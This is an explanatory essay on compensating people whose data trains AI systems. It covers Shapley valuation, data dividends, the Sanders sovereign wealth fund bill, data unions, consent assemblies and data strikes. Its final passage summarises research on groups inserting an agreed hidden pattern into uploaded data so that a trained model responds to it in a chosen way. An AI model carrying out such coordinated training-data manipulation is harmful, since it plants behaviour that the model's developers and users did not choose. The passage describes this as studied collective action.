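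Marginal values are easier to estimate than Shapley values, but the evidence on whether they are a good substitute is mixed. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019) cites experiments in which estimates of marginal value closely tracked Shapley values. But when Ghorbani and Zou used marginal value to search three datasets for wrongly labelled examples, it did about as well as random checking in two of them. Methods that need less computation look for training texts that resemble a model's output. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Kandpal and Raffel say they think these methods are probably too inaccurate for deciding who gets paid.

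Mathematics can suggest roughly how much one person's data is worth. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) assumes that contributors come from one large population and that small changes in the mix of data have small effects. A person's Shapley value then depends mainly on how much data she supplies, how usefully it differs from everyone else's and how many contributors there are. As the number of contributors *I* grows, her Shapley value shrinks in proportion to log(*I*)/*I*. With 100 million contributors, the leading term in the paper's approximation makes the Shapley value of someone with unusual data about nineteen times her marginal value, though that marginal value is minute. If her data is typical, the leading term disappears.

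The model assumes that a dataset's value depends on the mix of data it contains, not on its size. This is doubtful for AI training, where more data usually helps. For ordinary holiday pictures, calculating each person's share would almost certainly cost more than the money to be shared. Some designs for data dividends avoid valuing each person's data.

The choice between equal and weighted shares matters more for people who sell their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside an AI trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it must share its AI revenue, it can raise the price of the creators' work and let the AI take all the weaker creator's customers. Her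 share of the revenue is enough to keep her supplying data, and she earns more than she would without the payment, even though she no longer sells any work.

An equal split can keep the weaker creator on the platform even if her data adds little to the AI, whereas a split by contribution may not pay her enough to stay. The model has only two creators, so each has leverage, but a platform with 100 million users would not change its prices to keep one user.

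### How other people's data lowers the price

A low market price does not necessarily mean that people don't mind giving their data away. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains how prices can fall to almost nothing even when some people mind a great deal.

In their simplest example, a platform wants information about two users who are so alike that data from either reveals nearly everything about the other. Suppose the information about each is worth $1 to the platform, and the first user values her privacy at $0.50, so she is willing to sell. Once she has sold, the second user has hardly any privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing. But the second user's sale also exposes the first, so the platform can pay the first user almost nothing too.

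If the second user values her privacy at less than $1, the information is worth more to the platform than to her, and the only problem is that the platform keeps the gain. If she values it at $100, she loses far more than the platform gains, and the price does not reflect her loss. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. They propose an intermediary that alters each person's data so that it reveals less about others.

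*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The company has to compensate each consumer only for the harm she suffers from her own disclosure. It pays nothing for what her data reveals about other people, or for what theirs reveals about her. As the number of consumers grows, each consumer's data adds less information, and the gap between the data's value and its price widens. Sharing data can also help other people, as when drivers' locations reveal a traffic jam.

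Both models are about learning the characteristics or preferences of particular people, so they fit a company that builds profiles or recognises faces better than one that trains an AI system to recognise beaches. Ana's beach pictures are cheap simply because they are easy to replace. In both situations, the price one person can get alone is poor evidence of what the data is worth in bulk, or of how much that person minds its use. A court that based Ana's award on that price would make her weak bargaining position permanent. Users would have a much stronger position if they could withdraw their data together.

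The same weakness limits services that let people sell their own data. Verb, a marketplace described in *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (International Business Times, 2026), lets consumers set a price for data that AI developers and other companies might want. But a developer that finds the price too high can usually buy from someone else.

Companies that control whole archives get much more for data than individuals do. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report prices of $5,000 for a book, $1 to $4 for a minute of video and €0.30 to €2 for a music track. Of the 24 major deals they examined, only seven pay the people who made the material. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, counted 73 public deals and found six that mention sharing revenue with contributors.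 The only public amount among those six is $2,500. Disclosed payments for the deals without revenue sharing total $677.3 million, although the terms of most are secret. These sums are better evidence of what data is worth in bulk than any price an individual could negotiate, but they do not show how to divide that value among contributors.

### What it would cost to write the text again

Kandpal and Raffel use a different measure, *replacement cost*, which is what a developer would have to spend to create an equally useful dataset from scratch. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of paying people to write as much text as each model was trained on. They assumed that the writers would produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 2,000-word blog post would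 cost about $4 and a novel about $150.

Even so, for every model the text would have cost at least about ten times as much as the training. It would have cost about 300 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Several datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost with the annual revenue of ten developers, and it exceeded that revenue for three of them. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for newer models.

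Kandpal and Raffel meant their assumptions to be conservative, and for skilled writing they clearly are. Their method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. AI companies also pay far more than $3.85 an hour for expert help. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The estimate looks less conservative for casual writing, since it works out at about 0.2 cents a word, twice the rate Defined.ai quoted for text from consenting contributors.

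Those contributors were licensing text that already existed, as were most of the people whose words trained the 64 models. Someone who wrote 100,000 words on a forum would be due about $214 under this method. But she wrote them for other readers, and the developer's later copying took no more of her time. Many developers train on the same web pages, so if each paid the full replacement cost, she would receive her wages many times over.

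The method makes even less sense for photographs. If Ana spent one second taking each of 500 pictures, her labour would be worth $0.53. That happens to be close to her $0.60, but the time she spent taking the pictures has little to do with what they contributed or what the site owes her.

Kandpal and Raffel consider the objection that people routinely learn from published work without owing its authors anything. A software engineer may read a blog post about a programming language, use what she learned to speed up her company's products and get a raise, but she does not owe the blogger a share. The objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks people owe something for every benefit they receive, but it is less convincing when a company copies the work of millions of people to build a product that competes with some of them.

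The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much work developers obtained without paying for it than as a sum they owe. It supports the claim that contributors as a group supplied something very valuable, which is hard to see from the near-zero marginal values. Kandpal and Raffel suggest studying royalties, which would rise and fall with a model's revenue. They do not expect developers to pay the full cost in advance.

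### Whether free services were payment enough

Companies can reply that they have already compensated users with free services. Surveys suggest that users value these services highly. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered Americans a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for money. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month, and $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. Ana's $0.60 looks trivial next to these figures.

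But these figures measure how much people benefit from a service, not what they agreed to give for it. A diner might hand over a month's wages rather than go three days without water, but a restaurant that serves him free tap water has not bought anything from him. The figures also partly reflect people's wish not to be left out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram while others stayed, yet many would have preferred that nobody used either.

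Whittington and Hoofnagle (2012), in *Unpacking Privacy's Price*, object to treating the exchange of data for services as a simple swap. Someone who buys an orange knows what she is giving and getting, and the exchange is soon over. Joining a social network takes seconds, but the exchange can last for years. Once the company has the user's data, it can change the terms or pass the data on, and she cannot easily see this or take back what she gave. What the company eventually sells "may not even be foreseeable to the creator" of the service. The two sides could therefore never have compared the service with everything the user would give for it.

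Whittington and Hoofnagle wrote about social networks in 2012, when leaving one was arguably harder than leaving a photo site. Europeans have since gained stronger rights to delete their data and take copies elsewhere. But their point about exit applies even more to AI training, because training is hard to undo.

Their objection does not show that Ana, with her years of free storage, received too little, so the companies' reply refutes a complaint about the amount. It does not refute the scope objection, because generous compensation for one permission does not give the company another. The reply is also weaker if advertising had already covered the cost of storage. If Bergemann and colleagues are right, a company that compensates users with services can give them too little, just as one that pays cash can, because each user's service need only make up for her own loss.

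In *Free*, Hoofnagle and Whittington (2013) argue that a service with a price of zero can still have a cost. They note that one court denied users of free services the protection of California consumer law because it did not regard them as consumers. It would be unfair for companies to call a service free when users seek that protection, but call it payment for their data when users ask for a share of the proceeds.

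*Free* proposes, among other reforms, that a company must establish a regular price for a service before advertising it as free. This rule would also help to value data. Suppose Ana's site had offered the same storage for $2 a month to people who did not want to license their pictures for any other use. If she had understood the difference and chosen the free version, the site could reasonably say that it had paid her $2 a month for the licence. Since it offered no such choice, nobody can tell how much of her storage, if any, was payment for the right to sell her pictures.

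## Data dividends

A government can share the gain from Ana's pictures without working out what they were worth. It can charge the companies that profit from data and spend the money on the public, in cash or in public goods. Such a payment is a *data dividend*. Its designers mainly have to decide which companies pay and on what base, such as revenue, output or shares, and who receives the money and in what form.

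A data dividend can answer the sharing objection without settling whether anyone validly consented. Unlike a claim for unjust enrichment, a tax does not depend on what Ana's licence covered. The AI developer would owe the same tax whether she had agreed to AI training, misunderstood the terms or never dealt with the site. If everyone received an equal payment, her sister, who never had an account, would get as much as Ana.

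A dividend can also be retroactive, paying people for data that developers already have. In a data market, buyers pay for data they do not yet have, and the price encourages people to supply more. A payment now cannot change how many pictures Ana took in 2012, so a retroactive dividend has to be fair but does not have to create the right incentive. This makes it less important to value each person's data precisely. But a developer that already has the data has no commercial reason to pay for it, so a law would normally have to require payment.

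### A tax on dependence on data

In February 2019, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a data dividend so that consumers could share in the wealth companies create from their data, but he left its design open. An informal team of scholars and practitioners, the California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), then drafted a plan. The group argued that data is valuable mainly in bulk. Nobody would buy one seam of a shirt, but a factory can combine many workers' seams and sell the shirts. The group therefore preferred taxing companies and spending the money on everyone, instead of paying each person for their own data.

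The main tax would apply to a company's Californian revenue, at a rate that rises with what the group called "data dependence", measured by the number of Californians whose data the company stores. A car dealer that uses data to schedule appointments would probably owe nothing, while a large social network would owe a lot. The group chose to tax revenue rather than profit because many data-heavy companies make little profit while they expand. A second tax, at a flat rate, would apply to sales of personal data to third parties.

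Ana's photo site might owe both taxes on its Californian business. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much an AI developer depends on data, because a new developer may have few users and still train its model on billions of scraped pages. The group suggested that the definition of a user could eventually cover any identifiable person in a dataset. That would include people whose pages a developer had scraped, but developers would struggle to count them.

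The group did not recommend rates, but it supposed that a modest dividend tax might add 10% to the $13.1 billion California expected to collect in corporate tax in 2019. That would be $1.31 billion, or about $33 a year for each of the state's roughly 40 million residents. The group thought this too little to reduce inequality. It also worried that revenue would fall in a recession and that legislators would cut school funding to protect a popular dividend.

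It recommended spending the money on public services, such as education, or on savings accounts that the state would open for children at birth. One plan the group cited would give $50,000 to $60,000 to each child born into the poorest quarter of families. At $50,000 a child, $1.31 billion would pay for only about 26,000 accounts in a state of 40 million people. The case for public goods is stronger for things that residents cannot easily buy separately with $33 each, such as a public internet network.

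### Who gains when payments follow contribution

The working group also rejected payments based on what each person's data contributed, partly because of simulations that Vincent, Li and colleagues ran in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*. They used ten datasets for tasks such as predicting income, detecting spam and judging whether a review was favourable. They estimated each example's marginal value from the change in a model's error, then compared several rules for turning these estimates into payments.

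The rules differ mainly in how they treat data that makes a model worse. Suppose four people share $100, and their data changes a model's score by −90, 0, 1 and 9 points.

| Rule | −90 points | 0 points | 1 point | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: raise all scores until the lowest is zero | $0 | $32 | $33 | $35 |
| Clip: treat negative scores as zero | $0 | $0 | $10 | $90 |
| Absolute value: ignore minus signs | $90 | $0 | $1 | $9 |
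| Bins: pay the top half twice as much as the bottom half | $17 | $17 | $33 | $33 |

Harmful data can help engineers find wrongly labelled examples, so paying someone $90 for it is less perverse than it looks. The shift rule comes close to an equal split here because one very low score raises all the others by the same large amount.

Vincent, Li and colleagues measured inequality in their simulations with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and 100 if one person receives everything. The shift rule gave nearly equal payments when each person had supplied one record. Clipping and absolute values raised the index to around 80 in some cases, about twice the figure for American incomes. When people could supply many records, as with reviews on Yelp and Amazon, payments were unequal even under the shift rule, because a few people had written a large share of the reviews.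 That inequality almost disappeared when the researchers added up each reviewer's effects before applying the rule.

Some rules also favoured particular groups. In the income dataset, the absolute-value rule gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In a credit dataset, it gave people under 40 one and a half times as much as older people. Such differences are hard to call a reward for merit, since people cannot change their age to make their records more useful.

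These figures should not be applied directly to chatbots, because the models only sorted examples into categories and the estimates were least accurate for the neural network, the model most like modern AI. The neural network estimates had a correlation of 0.24 with the results of actual retraining, compared with an average of 0.93 for the simplest method. But the simulations show that the choice of formula, which looks like a technical detail, can determine who gets most of the money.

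### A fee for each generated word

The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose a dividend that avoids valuing each person's data. Under the proposal in their essay *The AI Dividend* (2023), large companies would pay $0.001 for each word their AI generates, with similar fees for images and other output, and the US Commerce Department would divide the money equally among all residents. A policy page of the same name would limit the payments to adults.

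The proposed dividend was expected to pay each resident a couple of hundred dollars a year. To pay $200, companies would have to generate 200,000 chargeable words per person each year, or about 550 a day. For roughly 340 million residents, that comes to 68 trillion words and $68 billion in fees a year. Paying only the 267 million or so adults would take about 53 trillion words. These words could come from chatbot conversations and from text that other businesses generate using a large company's model, since the fee would cover both.

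Raghavan and Schneier argue that the fee would leave a strong incentive to develop AI, because generated text would be affordable for most uses even if the fee were 100 times the cost of producing it. This is plausible for a 500-word letter, which would carry a 50-cent fee, but less so for a program that writes and discards ten million words while testing solutions to a problem. If the drafts counted as output, the fee would be $10,000, even if none of the solutions worked. A tax on profit would discourage such experiments less.

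They argue for equal payments because nobody can reliably tell whose data produced which output, and because paying by the word would encourage people to publish "endless drivel". The worry about drivel applies only to future writing, since a dividend for posts written before 2023 could not encourage anyone to write more of them. The difficulty of tracing contributions is a better reason, because estimating Shapley values takes so much computation.

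An equal data dividend would pay a volunteer who moderated a forum for ten years the same as someone who had never posted anything. That is unfair if the dividend is a wage for contributing data, but easier to defend if it is a share in a common resource. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents from an oil fund for decades, whether or not they helped extract the oil. But anyone who defends equal payments this way can no longer describe them as payment for the recipient's own data.

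The plan would also exclude people abroad, although developers train on data from all over the world. Raghavan and Schneier reply that American data is the most valuable for AI used in the United States, and that other countries could charge fees on AI used within their own borders. Each country's revenue would then depend on how much AI its people used, not on how much data they had contributed. A country whose programmers had published a lot of useful code would collect very little if its people seldom used AI.

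People who object to the training itself have a more serious complaint, because companies that paid into the fund would receive a compulsory licence to train on public data. If Ana's pictures were public, she might receive $200 a year but lose any right to keep them out of future models. The plan would preserve copyright claims against a model's output, but most people who object to training on their posts are not complaining that a model copied them word for word.

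A data dividend does not have to give developers a licence to use people's data. A thief owes income tax on what he steals, but paying it does not make him the owner. Similarly, a government could charge developers a fee and still let people refuse the use of their data or sue over it. Developers would like this much less than a licence, since they would pay the fee without gaining legal certainty.

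Raghavan and Schneier's exemption for licensed data does little to encourage companies to ask permission for old data. A product would be exempt only if all its data was private and the creators had explicitly granted AI rights when they created the data. A developer that got Ana's full agreement in 2025 to use her 2012 pictures would owe the same fee as one that had never asked. A developer that licensed almost all of its data would also get no reduction.

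### Half the shares of large AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public own half of the country's largest AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he gives two reasons that do not fit together well. He says that AI companies have essentially stolen the work of millions of people, and that AI uses a public resource, "the accumulated knowledge, creativity and labor of mankind", whose wealth the public should share.

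If the companies stole the work, the people who made it should be paid first, including those outside the United States. Treating the work as a public resource gives everyone a claim, but makes it less clear that anyone stole it from its creators. Sanders compares AI to the oil that finances public funds in Alaska and Norway. The comparison is imperfect because the public never owned Ana's pictures as a state can own oil. The working group's argument about shirts supports his case better, because much of the value comes from combining millions of people's data, and no single contributor can claim that part as her own.

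His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax, paid in new shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related revenue. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the US Treasury, which would then own half the company. If the company later issued more shares to anyone else, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Companies with other large businesses would first have to separate them from their AI business.

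A levy of half the shares of AI companies is a poor way to pay people for their data. Makers of AI chips, data centres and advanced robots would also owe half their shares, even if they had trained nothing on personal data. A developer that had paid for every picture in its training set would owe as much as one that had scraped them all. Including all these companies makes more sense if the aim is to share the gains from AI as a whole.

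#### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a person

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill would also let Congress spend the money on health care, education and housing, so people would receive that much only if all of it went to direct payments.

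The larger problem is where the cash would come from. The fund would hold shares, and the bill bars any payment that would require selling them. Sanders said the money would come from the dividends companies pay shareholders, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

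Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology shares typically pay about a tenth of the promised 5% dividend, because the companies prefer to reinvest their profits. At that rate, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. The companies could pay more, but they would then have less to invest in the growth that was supposed to enrich the fund.

Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion after the government had taken half of each company with the stated aim of being able to slow it down. If the fund were worth a quarter less, a 5% payment would fall to about $770 a person. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government could not lose money on the purchase of shares it had not bought, but people who relied on the payments would lose income if payments fell. Alaska's annual payment,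 for example, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

#### Investment and public control

A tax on existing shares cannot undo past investment, but this one would also apply to new companies once they passed the revenue threshold. Suppose an investor can spend $10 million on shares in a young AI company and expects them to be worth $15 million when it succeeds. If the company then has to double its number of shares, hers will be worth about $7.5 million, so she will probably invest elsewhere. The company would also have a strong reason to keep its AI revenue just under $200 million. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes rules against moving offshore to escape the tax, but they would not remove either incentive.

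The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists supplied by Congress. They would vote the public's shares and choose directors for the companies. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. Cameron argues that the government cannot sustainably use its shares both to control the companies and to raise money, because it must sell them to realise their value. This overstates the problem, since an owner can vote and collect dividends at the same time. But the two aims can still conflict, because a commissioner who blocks a profitable product to protect workers may reduce everyone's cheque.

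The same conflict could affect people who want AI companies to use less of their data. One commissioner would have to be an expert in privacy, but privacy is not among the goals the commissioners must promote. If a developer wanted to train on another archive like Ana's, the public would gain financially by allowing it. Some members of the Clearview class objected to their stake in that company for a similar reason.

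BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action after 18 June 2026, when Sanders introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Proposals from AI companies and other politicians

Some AI companies support milder versions of the idea. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and Anthropic suggested national funds with stakes in AI. In an essay that Roll Call describes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments could finance a basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising taxes on investment gains. He thought this would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

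In July 2026 OpenAI was reported to have offered the government 5% of its shares if other large AI companies did the same. Cameron notes a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected such a plan. A 5% stake in the companies covered by Sanders's estimate would be worth about $700 billion. If those companies paid a 0.5% dividend, each American would receive about $10 a year.

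In June, Chen (2026) reported in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* that senior officials in Donald Trump's administration were also exploring ways to use public stakes to share AI's gains with the public. Asked in October about taking a national share, Trump said, "I might." James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, made an AI dividend central to his economic platform before the November election. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told supporters that if companies used "our collective intellectual property", "we want our royalty checks".

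Talarico's argument is about data, whereas Amodei's is mainly about jobs, so they can lead to different payments. If the purpose is to help people whose work AI has replaced, an illustrator who has lost her customers should receive more than a retired banker with a secure pension. If the purpose is to share the value of common data, both may have an equal claim. A company could accept Amodei's argument while denying that it owed anyone for training data.

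### A presumption that common data earned the profit

Nicholas Vincent, who led the 2019 simulations and helped to write the Californian report, proposed a tax in June 2026 that is more closely tied to data than Sanders's. It would start from the presumption that part of the profit from a highly capable AI system came from data the public had produced, such as Wikipedia articles, open-source code and public posts. The more capable the system, the more its owner would have to explain. A company could reduce its tax by showing that some of the system's abilities came from data it had acquired fairly.

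In his example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents, meaning profits beyond what investors would need to find the business worthwhile. The government presumes that half of this, $5 billion, came from common data. If the company shows that licensed or otherwise properly governed sources supplied half of the data contribution, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. At a hypothetical tax rate of 20%, the company would owe $500 million, or about $1.50 for each American. Even if the government took the whole $2.5 billion, each person would receive only about $7 from this one company.

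The 50% share is a placeholder, not an experimental result. But Vincent's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has records of what it bought and copied. The developer would list its datasets, document how it got each one, and run experiments to show what the model could no longer do without them. Independent auditors would check the results. Such experiments are expensive, but comparing the contributions of a few dozen large datasets is far more practical than comparing those of 100 million people.

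Taxing rents should also discourage investment less than taking half of a company's shares, provided that officials can distinguish rents from the profit that investors need. That is difficult when a company has spent heavily for years on research that might have failed. Vincent would also prefer a global fund, because people around the world produced the common data, but he thinks national funds are more realistic, with treaties that direct part of their revenue to international public goods. Contributors abroad would get something only if the countries that collected the tax agreed to share it.

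For Ana, the difficulty is what counts as fair acquisition. The developer that paid her site $60 million has a contract and can prove where the pictures came from. If that were enough, the developer could reduce its tax by buying archives whose users had never agreed to the sale and received none of the money. The tax would then encourage more deals like the one she objects to. To prevent this, auditors would have to check whether the site's users had agreed to the deal, or whether anyone had negotiated it for them.

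## Collective bargaining over data

The photo site negotiated with the AI developer for itself and kept the $60 million. Nobody negotiated on behalf of its 100 million users. A *data union*, an organisation that negotiates for many people over the use of their data, might have won them better terms.

Ana can get almost nothing by bargaining alone, because the developer would hardly notice the loss of her pictures. If 60 million users refused together, the developer would have a much poorer archive and a reason to make an offer. In the earlier three-person example, each person's data had a marginal value of $0, but any two of them could take away the whole $90 by refusing together. A group can also share the cost of expert help. A lawyer's bill of $200,000 is a fifth of a cent for each of the site's users.

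Even a union that won the full $60 million and spent nothing on staff could pay Ana only $0.60. It could do more for her by bargaining over conditions, such as keeping private albums out of the sale, blurring faces, or letting members withdraw before the developer trains its next model.

How much a union can do about consent already given depends on what its members can still withhold. If Ana's 2012 licence did not cover the sale, the site needs a new permission, which the union could sell or refuse on behalf of everyone who had authorised it. If the licence did cover the sale, the union has no permission left to sell for the old pictures, and can only threaten to withhold something else, such as future uploads, or organise members to use any legal right they have to object or demand deletion.

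### Data as labour

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued for paying people for their data in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*. He and four co-authors developed the idea in an economics paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl defended it at greater length that year in their book *Radical Markets*. Companies usually treat data as capital, which belongs to whoever collected it. The rival view is that users produce data as workers produce goods, and that companies should pay them for it.

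In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a shorter account for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl blame low pay on *monopsony*, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. They doubt that competition alone would fix this, because large networks attract users by being large. They therefore want data labour unions, which could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data, and they raise the possibility of a minimum data wage.

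A user resembles a factory worker in her bargaining position, even though taking holiday pictures does not feel like work and Ana would have taken hers without a photo site. The user deals with a much larger buyer that can easily replace her, and what she supplies earns little without the company's equipment. Labour law lets workers in that position act together, even if they enjoy their jobs.

The argument is weaker for old data. Better pay might persuade people to label images more carefully next year, but it cannot improve what Ana uploaded in 2012. She also has no claim to back pay, since no minimum data wage existed then. The comparison supports her right to organise now but does not settle what the site owes her for the past.

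### Who decides, and for whom

In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), Lanier and Weyl propose organisations called *mediators of individual data*. A mediator would negotiate royalties or wages for its members, handle their accounts and set standards for the data they supply. It could take several legal forms.

| Form | Who decides | To whom they owe duties |
|---|---|---|
| Data union | Leaders whom the members elect, sometimes with a vote on each deal | The members |
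| Data trust | Trustees, within limits set by the trust's founding document | The beneficiaries, who need not have joined |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, and the directors they elect | The cooperative, which its members own |

A cooperative would give Ana real influence if it had 200 members, but with 100 million she would depend on its directors. A trust could protect people who never signed anything. If its founding document named everyone shown in the pictures as a beneficiary, the trustees would have to consider Ana's sister's interests. But beneficiaries may find it hard to remove trustees who sell too cheaply, and many lawyers doubt that personal data is property that a trust can hold. A data trust would probably have to manage people's contractual and legal rights over their data instead.

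Funding matters as much as legal form. A union that keeps 10% of each licence fee earns nothing when its members refuse a deal, so its leaders have a reason to recommend acceptance. A membership fee would remove that incentive, but few people would pay one to protect $0.60.

### Consent assemblies

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a *consent assembly*, in which a randomly selected group decides for a whole population. They base it on the citizens' assemblies that have advised governments on subjects such as abortion and climate change. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then choose 30 to 200 of the volunteers so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age and gender. A consent assembly might also need a mix of attitudes to privacy. Its members would question companies and independent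 experts, then accept a use of data, accept it with conditions or refuse it. The assembly would pass on a recommendation only if at least 75% agreed.

One of the paper's two fictional scenarios closely resembles Ana's case. A start-up wants to train a generative model and offers to pay several platforms for their users' old images. The users had agreed to something like "sharing data with third parties", and the platforms cannot trace everyone in the pictures. At the platforms' request, the data protection authority organises an assembly. It includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's photographs. Women and racialised people also meet in a separate assembly. The main assembly refuses because users could not have known about this technology when they agreed. The companies may ask again about images that people uploaded after learning that generative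 AI existed.

Kyi and colleagues wrote this ending themselves, so it doesn't show what a real assembly would decide. It also avoids the harder case, in which the assembly accepts. A refusal costs people who would have said yes at most a payment, but an acceptance would let a hundred strangers permit something that Ana opposes. An assembly's approval therefore seems more suitable as a safeguard added to individual choice, like the ethics committee that checks a biobank's new studies. Under the 75% rule, the assembly recommends nothing if 60 of 100 members favour a sale, which leaves open whether the platforms may go ahead. They should not, because they asked for permission and did not get it.

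European law does not currently treat a group's decision as each person's consent. Kyi and colleagues suggest recording assemblies' decisions in codes of conduct under the GDPR, or eventually making them a new legal basis for processing data.

### Experiments on data strikes

In a *data strike*, users withhold or delete their data to make a company's systems work less well. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system using two public MovieLens datasets, one with a million ratings by 6,040 people and another about twenty times as large. For a person who liked five films in a test sample, they counted how many of those five appeared in the system's top five for that person. With everyone's data, the system trained on the smaller dataset found 77.4% of the films people liked.

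Each simulated striker deleted her ratings but kept using the system as a guest, so it could show her only the films with the highest average ratings. A strike by 30% of users lowered the score from 77.4% to 76.7%. This removed half the benefit of personal recommendations, because using average ratings alone scored only 1.4 percentage points below the full system. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered the score to that of a method from 1999.

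| Result of a 30% strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The last row matters most for AI training. In the larger dataset, nearly all the damage was to the strikers' own recommendations, which the system could not personalise without their histories. An image generator can draw Ana a beach without her old pictures, so a strike against its developer would have to make the model worse for everyone. In the larger dataset, a strike by 30% of users barely did that. Film ratings are a poor guide to the exact numbers for generative AI, but losing any one group's data will generally hurt a company less if it has more data than it needs.

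People with unusual data have more power. When half the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, accuracy fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and 0.09% for men. A strike by half the horror fans hurt other horror fans about seven times as much as it hurt everyone else. Speakers of a small language, or illustrators who share a rare technique, might likewise be able to threaten a developer that could ignore a strike by a much larger group of holiday photographers. But their strike would also make the product worse for people like themselves, and Vincent and colleagues think this could put some of them off joining.

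Users can also put pressure on a company by giving their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated this in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, using two recommendation systems, an image classifier and a detector of abusive comments. If 20% of users gave their data to a small rival, its system closed at least 80% of the gap between a crude baseline and the large company's performance. With 5% of users, it closed half the gap. If 30% also deleted their data from the large company, the gap narrowed by at most another five percentage points.

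This tactic suits old data unusually well, because Ana can copy her 2012 pictures to a rival without taking them back from the site. But it helps only people who accept AI training and prefer one developer to another. Someone who objects to the training itself would increase the number of models that use her pictures. Each extra seller also gives developers another source, which may push the price down.

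### The old archive stays with the company

The simulated strikers deleted their past data, and the company then retrained its system without it. Real companies seldom retrain after users delete their data. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that a strike's effect depends on how well regulation can force companies to retrain or delete their models regularly. Without such rules, striking users withhold only their future data, and the company keeps what they have already supplied.

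In May 2024, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some programmers tried to delete or deface their old answers in protest. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts, since its terms gave it a permanent licence to what people had posted.

Users can also alter new data instead of withholding it. Suppose a share α of users insert an agreed pattern, such as a hidden watermark, into whatever they upload. The company then trains on the mixture

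$$P=\alpha P_1+(1-\alpha)P_0$$

where *P*₁ is the altered data and *P*₀ is everyone else's. The group wants the model to respond to its pattern in a chosen way. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies what happens when several groups do this at once and when members make mistakes in the agreed changes, and cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that small, similar groups organise more effectively. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also models several groups, each with its own rule for editing data. The larger α is, the better the group's chances, and an archive that the company copied years ago makes α smaller.

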